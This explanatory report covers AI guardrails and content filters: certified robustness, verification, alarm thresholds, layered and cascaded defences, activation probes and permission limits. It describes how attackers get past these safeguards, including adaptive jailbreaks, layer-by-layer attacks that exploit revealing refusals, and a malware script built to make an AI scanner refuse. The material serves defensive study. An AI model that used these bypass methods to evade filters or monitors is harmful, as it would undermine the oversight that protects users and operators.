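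Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common verdict, and p_B the probability of the next most common. No change shorter than R can then alter the smoothed verdict:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

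The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof considers the worst-case classifier consistent with these probabilities, which has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With two possible verdicts, the original verdict keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) after a change of length d. In the example, that minimum is 75 per cent for a change of length 0.3 and 50 per cent for one of length 0.64, at which point the verdict can flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't guarantee the verdict for any longer change.

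Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an image's pixel values are scaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 steps to one value, or about 5 steps to each of 1,000 values. The attack on the toy linear filter changed 1,000 features by 0.1 each, a length of about 3.2, which is far outside the guarantee.

More noise extends the radius but makes the input harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

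| Radius | Correct within the whole radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These are early results, and researchers have since improved the method by cleaning up the noisy copies with an image-generation model before classifying them.

The operator also needs more computing time, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network and estimating it takes repeated runs. Suppose σ = 0.5, there are two possible verdicts, and every run returns the same one. At 99.9 per cent confidence, 100 runs support a radius of about 0.75, 1,000 runs about 1.23, and 10,000 runs about 1.60. A filter that screens every message can rarely do even 100 runs on each one.

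### Why a guarantee about distance says little about rewording

A certified radius is useful only if short changes are the ones an attacker would make. Consider a simple representation of text that records which words a message contains, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Compare three messages:

| Message | Distance from the first | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| The invoice has been paid | 0 | |
| The invoice has not been paid | 1.0 | Opposite |
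| We have settled your bill | 3.2 | Same |

Adding "not" changes one feature by 1, so the distance is 1. The paraphrase removes five words and adds five others, so the distance is √10, or about 3.2. A guarantee with a radius of 2 would require the filter to treat the first two messages alike, although they contradict each other. It would not cover the third. A radius of 0.64 would not cover replacing a single word, which has a distance of √2, or about 1.4.

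Modern filters use representations in which paraphrases tend to lie closer together, but no fixed distance separates rewordings from changes of meaning. Kezins and colleagues give this as one reason the guarantees used for images don't carry over to guardrails.

Smoothing is also hard to apply to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that adding bell-curve noise has no clear meaning when a message consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that read images and text together, but its guarantee covers only the image.

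The SmoothLLM method changes random characters instead of adding numerical noise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) says SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change, which rarely holds in practice. In tests on two kinds of attack, success fell gradually as more characters changed, so the paper replaces the assumption with a probability that the attack fails, estimated from such tests. This is more realistic, but the estimate applies only to attacks that resemble the ones tested. A harmful request in plain language can remain clear after several typing errors, so there is no reason to expect it to fail at the same rate.

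### Formal verification and its limits of scale

Formal verification checks a finished network without altering its verdicts. The user specifies a set of inputs and the verdict they should all receive. The verifier then proves that every input in the set receives that verdict, finds one that doesn't, or runs out of time.

Many verifiers carry ranges of values through the network. If one number lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If the range for the final score stays above the threshold, the whole set is certain to be flagged. But simple ranges don't capture how numbers depend on each other. For an x between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, yet the range calculation gives anything from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Verifiers correct them by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether the input to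 a ReLU is positive or negative. If that sign is undecided for 50 ReLUs, there can be 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion.

The field has an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report strong results on its own terms. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers created with an AI coding assistant in two months, settled 3,108. The networks in these problems are far smaller than guardrails, however:

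| Network | Parameters |
|---|---:|
| Competition: sentence classifier | about 4,000 |
| Competition: malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million |
| Competition: largest image classifier | 138 million |
| Smaller HaloGuard model | 800 million |
| Original Llama Guard | 7 billion |

The difficulty of checking a problem depends on what the attacker can change as well as on the network's size. In some of the problems for the largest network, the attacker can change only one pixel, which is much easier to check than a small change to all 150,528 values.

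The sentence classifier comes closest to a text filter, and its developers suggest that such verified models could screen inputs for larger systems. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The developers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and tried to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the correct verdict. The box is based on actual rewordings rather than an arbitrary distance. But other rewordings may fall outside it, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

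Kezins and colleagues accepted similar limits when they checked only the final layer of their guardrails. Their proofs failed in every configuration, partly because the classifiers missed some harmful text. Several of the toxic examples used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the thresholds, so no box containing them could have passed. The team also estimated what share of toxic inputs would score above the threshold, and got 90, 80 and 55 per cent for the three classifiers. These estimates assume that future toxic inputs follow the same statistical pattern, which an attacker has no reason to do.

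Even for small networks, proofs take time and usually require special training that reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2 steps out of 255 on changes to each pixel value, one classifier labelled 85.4 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the right answer for 60.3 per cent. For another 14.3 per cent, the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds. With a limit of 8 steps, accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 57 per cent and the guaranteed share to about 35 per cent. Verifiers are software and can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample.

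### Thresholds when harm is rare

The proofs and training methods above leave the choice of threshold to the operator, and the right choice depends on how common harmful inputs are. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and falsely flags 1 per cent of the rest produces 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are correct.

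In general, if h is the share of traffic that is harmful, c the share of harmful inputs caught and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = (c × h) / (c × h + f × (1 − h))

Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent with the same catch rate leaves about 1,000 false alarms per million exchanges, and about 9 per cent of all alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, a million exchanges create about 336 hours of work at the 1 per cent false alarm rate and about 37 hours at 0.1 per cent. If the filter blocks automatically instead, users have harmless exchanges blocked. Sending flagged exchanges to a second, more accurate filter can reduce both the review work and the number of harmless exchanges blocked.

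Altered inputs make the problem worse because an alteration that lowers the score moves a harmful input in among the harmless ones. Assume that the scores of harmless and harmful inputs each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that alterations lower the harmful scores by one and a half standard deviations. Starting from the better of the two filters, the results per million exchanges are:

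| Situation | Harmful caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered inputs, original threshold | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Altered inputs, original threshold | 56 | 1,000 | 5.3% |
| Altered inputs, lowered threshold | 95 | 55,900 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold restores the catch rate but adds about 1,400 false alarms for each additional harmful exchange caught. The scores of harmless exchanges are densest near the centre of their distribution, so each further step down adds more false alarms than the one before.

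The classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained show how much this varies between models. Their published precision and recall on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts give these counts at the two thresholds described earlier, one balanced and one low enough to catch every harmful text:

| Classifier | Balanced: caught | Balanced: false alarms | Low: caught | Low: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
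| BERT | 86 | 6 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 25 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | 100 | 3 |

The BERT classifier had to flag 53 more harmless texts to catch the last 14 harmful ones. The Llama classifier separated the two groups so well that its two thresholds were identical, and better separation helps an operator more than any threshold adjustment. A rate of 3 false alarms in 100 would still mean about 30,000 in a million exchanges, and a test with 100 harmless texts is too small to show whether a filter is good enough for that much traffic.

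### Attacks that cause false alarms

Some attackers want a filter to flag harmless material. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) showed that changes too faint for people to notice could make image guardrails report a violation in harmless pictures. An attacker could post such pictures online, and the service would then reject legitimate requests from people who used them.

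Across four openly available guardrails, the altered pictures caused false alarms in about 70 to 86 per cent of tests with realistic user requests. On one guardrail, about 80 per cent of the pictures were flagged for the specific offence the researchers had chosen, such as violent crime. A service that suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore punish innocent users. Shi and colleagues also warn that frustrated users may switch the safety checks off.

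The attack requires full access to the guardrail's parameters, which is a substantial limitation. Pictures made for one guardrail fooled the others less than 4 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the models process images. A company with a private guardrail is therefore much less exposed than one that uses a public model unchanged. Common image processing, such as compression and blurring, reduced the attack's success rate in one test from 78 per cent to between 61 and 71 per cent, so it isn't an adequate defence on its own. The study was an experiment and reports no criminal use of the method.

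Attackers have tried to exploit refusals in a real operation. *GuardBreaker* (September 2026), published on security company ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained text unrelated to its function but likely to make an AI scanner refuse to continue, apparently to stop the scanner before it reached the malicious code. ESET found the attempt but doesn't report that it worked.

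When a scanner's safety rules cause it to refuse a file, the result depends on how the surrounding software handles the refusal. If the software records "nothing found", malware can get through because of the refusal. If it marks the file as unexamined and holds it for another check, the attacker only delays the decision. The second policy is safer, but anyone who can easily trigger refusals can fill the queue with files that need attention.

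Induced false alarms limit how cautious a filter can usefully be. With a lower threshold, smaller changes to a harmless input are enough to get it flagged, so making a filter harder to evade may also make false alarms easier to induce. Developers can reduce this trade-off by including altered harmless inputs in training, as Qi and colleagues did, but they then have to test for both evasion and induced false alarms.

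### What a single filter can promise

A filter supplier can most easily support a statistical promise that states a miss rate and a false alarm rate, both measured at the same threshold on traffic like the customer's. The customer can check the false alarm rate within days by reviewing a sample of alarms, and can work out the highest rate it can accept from the number of alarms its staff can review. A team that can review 500 alarms per million exchanges needs a false alarm rate below 0.05 per cent, even if the filter then catches fewer attacks.

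A supplier can sometimes add a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes that someone has defined precisely. This could be worthwhile for a small malware classifier with a fixed list of measurements, if the guarantee covers the changes that attackers can make to a file. For a guardrail that reads free text, nobody has defined "the same request in other words" in a way that a verifier could use.

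No supplier can honestly promise that a text filter will stop a determined attacker, or that it will classify text correctly when the text lacks the information needed to judge it. A customer who needs either assurance must get it from the rest of the system, for example by restricting what a model can do after a harmful request gets past the filter.

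## When do several layers stop more attacks than one?

Several layers stop more attacks than one when each catches some of what the others miss. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and they often estimate its benefit by multiplying the layers' miss rates. That calculation is correct only if the layers' errors are unrelated, and tests of AI filters show that they often aren't. The benefit also depends on whether a single alarm is enough to block an input or the layers have to agree.

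### How shared errors change the arithmetic

Suppose two filters each miss 20 per cent of harmful inputs, and an input gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 20 per cent of the harmful inputs that passed the first, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If the second filter instead misses 70 per cent of those inputs, together they miss 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 per cent. The second filter's overall miss rate is 20 per cent in both cases, but it catches 80 per cent of the first filter's misses in one case and 30 per cent in the other.

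Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the filters' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same inputs. In the example the square root is 0.16, so a joint miss rate of 14 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.625. The two miss rates alone don't determine ρ, so an operator has to run both filters on the same inputs and count how often both miss.

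Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts the result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(average miss rate of one layer)

The average is the geometric mean, which is 20 per cent here. For the correlated pair, ln 0.14 / ln 0.2 = 1.22, so the two filters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

### Why filters make the same mistakes

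Filters trained on similar data tend to share errors for the same reason that attacks transfer between models. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails, lists shared training data, base models, definitions of harm and infrastructure as reasons layers fail together. Shared infrastructure can cause failures unrelated to machine learning. For example, if an application cuts long inputs short before sending them to any filter, every filter misses the removed text.

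Even filters with nothing in common will fail together if some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose 80 of every 100 harmful prompts are plain and 20 are hard, and that two filters err independently within each group:

| Prompts | Number | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 80 | 4 (5%) | 0.2 |
| Hard | 20 | 16 (80%) | 12.8 |
| All | 100 | 20 (20%) | 13.0 |

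The joint miss rate is 13 per cent, more than three times the product of the two filters' overall miss rates. An attacker can raise this rate by sending mostly hard prompts. If all the prompts were hard, each filter would miss 80 per cent and the pair would miss 64 per cent.

Software engineers encountered this problem long before guardrails existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. The paper also cites a study of code written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would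 have given. Other work it cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so better filters may also overlap more in the attacks they miss.

### Layers that differ in kind

A layer that works in a different way from the others has a better chance of catching what they miss. Yang tested this on filters that check the actions of AI agents, such as a command to delete a database. One filter was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on 560 actions that should have been blocked, and two of the pairs show the difference:

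| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge missed about half of what the first missed. Both came from the same company, but using judges from different companies helped little. A judge built on a DeepSeek model shared errors with the other judges about as strongly as they did with one another.

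Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But when the rule layer backed up three judges, the new rules caught nothing more, because the stack already stopped every action they newly detected. A supplier could truthfully advertise the lower miss rate even though a customer using this stack would gain no protection.

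A weak layer lets many attacks through even if it works differently from its partner. On a set of actions involving cloud services, which the original rules did not cover, the rule layer missed 52.9 per cent. Such a layer still lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two tend to make different errors. The rules and most of the test actions also came from the same project. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges shared more errors, about midway between independence and complete overlap.

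No attacker adapted to the filters in any of these tests. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the rule layer then adds no protection. Yang therefore warns that the results don't measure how well the whole stack protects against a deliberate attack.

### One alarm or two

Operators can combine two filters in opposite ways. Either filter may have the power to block an input, or both may have to flag it. If each filter misses 20 per cent of harmful inputs and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and all errors are independent, the results are:

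| Design | Harmful inputs missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One filter | 20% | 1% |
| Either may block | 4% | 1.99% |
| Both must flag | 36% | 0.01% |

When either filter can block an input, a harmless input has to pass both. If each filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs, independently of the other, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless input is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99 per cent. If both filters flagged exactly the same harmless inputs, the rate would stay at 1 per cent. The ideal second filter for this design therefore misses different attacks from the first but raises the same false alarms, and such a filter is hard to find.

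Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both effects on a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023. Any safeguard could stop a request, and the automated attacker had information on which defences were in place. One layer, a guard model, accounted for nearly all of the protection. Attacks succeeded on 74 per cent of harmful requests without any safeguards, on 3 per cent with the guard model alone and on 2 per cent with all seven layers. But the guard model was less effective against a second attack method, which got 19 per cent of requests past it with a thirtieth of the search effort.

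Without the guard model, the other six layers together let through 57 per cent of requests. The researchers had estimated 47 per cent by attacking each layer separately and counting the requests on which all six failed. The best of the six layers let through 65 per cent on its own, so stacking helped, but by less than half as much as the estimate implied. They also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

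False refusals were also more common than predicted. Based on the separate tests, the seven-layer stack was expected to refuse 60 of 100 harmless prompts, but it refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Two of the layers alter the model's input, which can make the model refuse more often and changes what other layers judge. The rates for such an old model are weak evidence about current products, but the same interactions can occur in any stack whose layers alter the input. Operators therefore have to test the assembled system on both harmless traffic and attacks.

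### Why a first-stage miss is final in a cascade

A cascade is a version of the second design, in which both filters must flag an input. A first filter that uses little compute screens everything and sends suspicious cases to a more accurate one, which makes the final decision. The operator sets the first filter's threshold very low to avoid the high miss rate in the table. This causes many false alarms, but the second filter clears most of them before they reach users.

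If the first stage catches 99 per cent of harmful inputs and the second catches 90 per cent of those, the cascade catches 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1 per cent. Of 1,000 harmful inputs, 10 pass the first stage and never reach the second, which misses 99 of the remaining 990. If an attacker finds a disguise that gets half of the inputs past the first stage, the cascade catches at most half, however good the second stage is. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn about this weakness in their own design, since the first stage is usually easier to fool.

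Cost is the main reason to accept the risk. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on one input, and the first stage escalates a share f of the traffic, then

average cost = C₁ + f × C₂

If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10 per cent of traffic, average compute per input is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what it would be if the second stage ran on everything. The first stage accounts for most of this, so making it more efficient saves far more than escalating fewer cases.

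### Anthropic's two cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cascades that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Both cascades replaced a single exchange classifier, a filter that judges a model's answer together with the prompt that produced it.

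The first cascade used two such classifiers, the smaller of which cost about a third as much as the larger. In the final system, an activation probe took over the first stage. The second stage runs only on escalated exchanges and combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are scores before the squeezing function, so they can be negative. If the threshold were 0, a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −1 would give 1.75, and the system would block the exchange even though the classifier's own score is below the threshold. Both scores count toward the decision, whereas in a basic cascade the second stage would overrule the first.

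| | First cascade | Final system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traffic escalated | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Cost compared with the exchange classifier | 5.4 times lower | over 40 times lower |
| Flag rate on real traffic | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-teaming attempts | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 5 | 1 |

The cascade design produced only part of the savings. In the first system, the newer second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction. The final system's flag rate, equal to 500 exchanges per million, comes from a month of shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic.

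To test robustness, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 for a method that could get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked for all eight questions.

That result is narrower than it may sound, because the one high-risk vulnerability that participants found might count as a universal jailbreak. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that works for more than five of the eight questions, so this one worked for six or seven. Elsewhere, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that consistently works for a majority of questions. For the first cascade, no bounty participant found a method that worked for all eight questions, but the researchers report that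 experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers report no comparable expert result for the final system.

The figures don't show that the final system was harder to break than the first cascade either. At the first cascade's rate of 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none is about 48 per cent. The tests better support the conclusion that Anthropic cut the computation required about eightfold between the two systems without an obvious loss of protection.

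### What the activation probe adds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and later turned them into monitors. Anthropic's probe scores the exchange at every token while the model is writing. During training, it averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. For example, one token that scores 8 and 15 that score −2 average about −1.4, which is below zero and counts as harmless. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 average 1, which is on the harmful side.

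The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe's errors also differ from those of other filters. The team tested several filters on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe did almost as well as the second-stage classifier, and combining the two worked better than either alone or a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Reading the model's activations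 instead of the text seems to make a filter different enough that combining it with a classifier helps.

A probe can fail completely against an attacker who targets it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, a probe on the model's middle layer blocked 89 per cent of plain harmful prompts but none of those that the attacker had adapted to it. The attacker could check each candidate prompt against the probe's verdict, which outsiders could not do so easily with a commercial system. Anthropic's 7,000 stored exchanges came from attacks on other systems, so they can't show how well its probe would resist attacks adapted to it. The later red-teaming is better evidence, because participants attacked the finished system.

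### Does stacking detectors solve the problem?

Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated 12 defences, argue that adding more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, because an attacker can fool a model and its detector at the same time. Apart from one proprietary product, the detectors they tested were all small classifiers of the same type, trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so a stack of them would probably make many of the same errors. They write that their attacks still worked when they combined guardrails, but they publish success rates only for each defence on its own.

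In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked a complete pipeline and reached a 71 per cent success rate against its layered filters. The same filters had stopped every request when the researchers tried existing attacks.

Differences in the layers may partly explain why these results seem to conflict with Anthropic's. Anthropic trained its filters for a narrow group of weapons topics, used private models and included a probe. The detectors in the other two studies were mostly open models, and those that Nasr and colleagues tested had the harder task of recognising planted instructions that often look like ordinary office messages.

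The attackers also had different advantages. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker saw confidence scores, and the attackers in *STACK* could see which layer had blocked them. Anthropic's participants could win money and had plenty of time, but the experts who broke the first cascade show that a bounty programme doesn't always attract the strongest attack.

The measures of success differ most of all. If an attack has a 71 per cent chance of working on each request, independently of the others, its chance of working on eight out of eight requests is 0.71⁸, or about 6 per cent. The same safeguards would look weak in a test that counts single requests and strong in one that counts only attacks that work on all eight. Real jailbreaks don't work independently on each request, so this isn't an estimate for any of these systems, but it shows why the headline figures aren't directly comparable.

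The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because all of them are consistent with the view that a skilled attacker can eventually get past layered filters but good layers can make this much slower. Even Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The remaining disagreement is about whether slowing attackers down is enough, which depends on the harm. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need many detailed answers, so blocking most of them still helps, whereas an attacker has to fool an agent only once to make it leak a customer database.

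It is also unclear how independently the layers in today's products fail. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda, lists this as an open question for AI agents and notes that a cascade can't correct errors that its stages share.

### Why a refusal should not reveal which layer acted

An attacker who knows which layer blocked a request can work on the layers one at a time. Suppose one in 100 variations of a request gets past the first filter, and one in 100 gets past the second. If each refusal shows which filter caused it, the attacker can find a feature that gets past the first, keep it, and then look for one that gets past the second. This takes about 100 + 100 = 200 attempts. If all refusals look the same, the attacker sees no progress until a variation gets past both filters at once, which takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts. The difference is smaller if the filters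 share errors, or if a feature that helps a request get past one filter makes it less likely to get past the other, but separate feedback still helps the attacker.

McKenzie and colleagues found that current products reveal which component blocked a request. Claude Opus 4 disclosed it, and with GPT-5 they could infer it. They recommend making refusals look the same whether they come from a filter or from the model itself, for example by having the model write the text in both cases. Response times can also reveal the layer, so they suggest sending a flagged request through the remaining stages before refusing it. This adds little computation, because a good system flags few requests.

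Uniform refusals do not stop an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues did this, and their attack worked on 33 per cent of requests against the target. They also advise developers to keep their filters and any closely related ones private, and to build them from data or models that outsiders don't have. That advice conflicts with the openness that lets smaller companies use and inspect guardrails such as Llama Guard. A company that starts from a public guardrail can at least retrain it on its own data.

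If a refusal gives no reason, an honest user whose harmless request is blocked can't tell what to change. Instead of giving a reason, the operator can let the user appeal to a person, and keep an internal record of which layer blocked the request so its staff can find and correct false alarms.

### Limiting what a miss can do

Some layers protect a system without judging the text. If an AI assistant has permission to read a calendar but not to send email, no wording will make it send any. Wherever a rule can be stated outside the model, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend fixed limits like this, such as read-only access by default, a cap on payments and a list of approved network addresses. These limits can contain bugs, but they don't share a text filter's blind spots.

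Limits reduce the harm of each miss instead of the number of misses. As a rough guide,

expected loss = number of attacks × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose an agent that pays invoices faces 1,000 fraudulent requests a year and its filters miss 5 per cent. If each missed request costs $10,000, the expected annual loss is $500,000. Capping payments without approval at $200 reduces that loss to $10,000. To achieve the same by detection alone, the operator would have to lower the miss rate to 0.1 per cent. The cap would also have to cover the total paid over a day or a week, or a fraudster could send more requests.

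Permissions should also depend on who is asking. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of a document that tells an agent to send a file to a web address. The application should treat that instruction as information about the document and refuse to act on it unless the user has separately authorised the transfer. The agent may still misread the document, but its mistake can't cause a leak through that route.

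Tight permissions work when the harm comes from an action, but they do little when the harmful thing is the answer itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. The safety of a chatbot with no tools therefore depends mostly on the filters and the model's own refusals. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't reply to messages.

When an action is sometimes necessary but a mistake would be serious, the application can ask a person to confirm it. The request should show the actual recipient and amount, taken from the pending command, because a manipulated model's description of the action might be misleading. Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who had to approve every command or file change by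 default and over time stopped paying close attention.

Anthropic responded with an automatic check that decides on most actions for the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The comparison comes from the product's maker, covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, and relies on a model to grade the harm. People who choose manual approval may also do riskier work. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a person is always the most reliable layer, and to ask for confirmation only for the few actions that can't be undone.

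An operator also has to make sure that somebody reviews the actions a filter escalates. One of the judges in Yang's tests escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those escalations counted as caught and 9.8 per cent if they didn't. The second figure applies in a company where nobody reviews the queue and the actions go ahead anyway.

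## What does context reveal that a single message does not?

Context can separate a harmful message from a harmless one even when their wording is identical. In the earlier example, 50 identical emails ask for payment into a new bank account, and one is from a fraudster. Suppose the filter can check whether each email came from an email account the supplier has used before, and 46 of them did. If the fraudster's email is among the other four, the filter can flag those four and catch the fraud with 3 false alarms, compared with 49 if it flagged all 50.

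This works only if the fraudster can't send from the supplier's account. An attacker can also write some of the context, such as a covering note or an earlier message, and that context may mislead the filter.

### Five kinds of context

Each of these harmless messages changes its meaning with one kind of context:

| Context | Message | One situation | Another situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt behind an answer | "Yes, you can leave it on all night." | The user asked about a night light | The user asked about an electric iron |
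| Earlier turns | "Delete the second one." | The conversation was about draft headlines | It was about customer records |
| The source of a text | "Send the minutes to Maria." | The user typed it as an instruction | It appears in an email the assistant is summarising |
| The user's verified role | "Show me everyone's salary." | The payroll manager is asking | A visitor is asking |
| The action about to happen | "I'll share the file now." | The file will go to a colleague | It will go on a public website |

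Prompts, earlier turns and documents give the filter more text to read. The application can look up other context, such as the user's role and the file's destination, so an attacker can't change it just by writing something.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on Anthropic's move from judging prompts and answers separately to judging them together. Its earlier safeguard against weapons questions used one filter for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers could get past both when the harm was apparent only if the prompt and answer were read together.

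An exchange classifier replaced both filters. It judges the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. The team set both systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and invited people to attack them:

| | Separate filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
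| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.00885 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new filter cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query by more than half, from 0.01871 to 0.00885. The paper describes this as a 2.2-fold improvement, but those rates give about 2.1.

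Fifteen vulnerabilities are too few to establish either figure. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all queries, so if the two systems were equally easy to break, we would expect three or four of the 15 to be in it. The chance of two or fewer would be about 25 per cent. The difference is even smaller for attacks that worked on all eight questions. At the other system's rate of four in 695,000 queries, we would expect 1.3 in the exchange classifier's 226,000, and participants found one. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack, and participants reported their own times.

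The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate filters and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier research had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. It may matter more that the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old answer filter, which is why the new system cost about 50 per cent more. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a larger model read the answers. Testing that model on answers alone would show how much seeing the prompt contributed.

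The better argument for the design is that it can detect connections between a prompt and its answer that two separate filters can't. The lower refusal rate on real traffic suggests that this need not make the system worse for ordinary users. Anthropic kept the approach in its later cascades, which removed the extra computation.

### Harm spread over several turns

A user can also spread a harmful request over several turns, none of which looks harmful alone. A guardrail can miss such a request even with the full conversation. *SpecGuard* (2026) points out that guard models given the whole history still don't judge how the turns relate over time.

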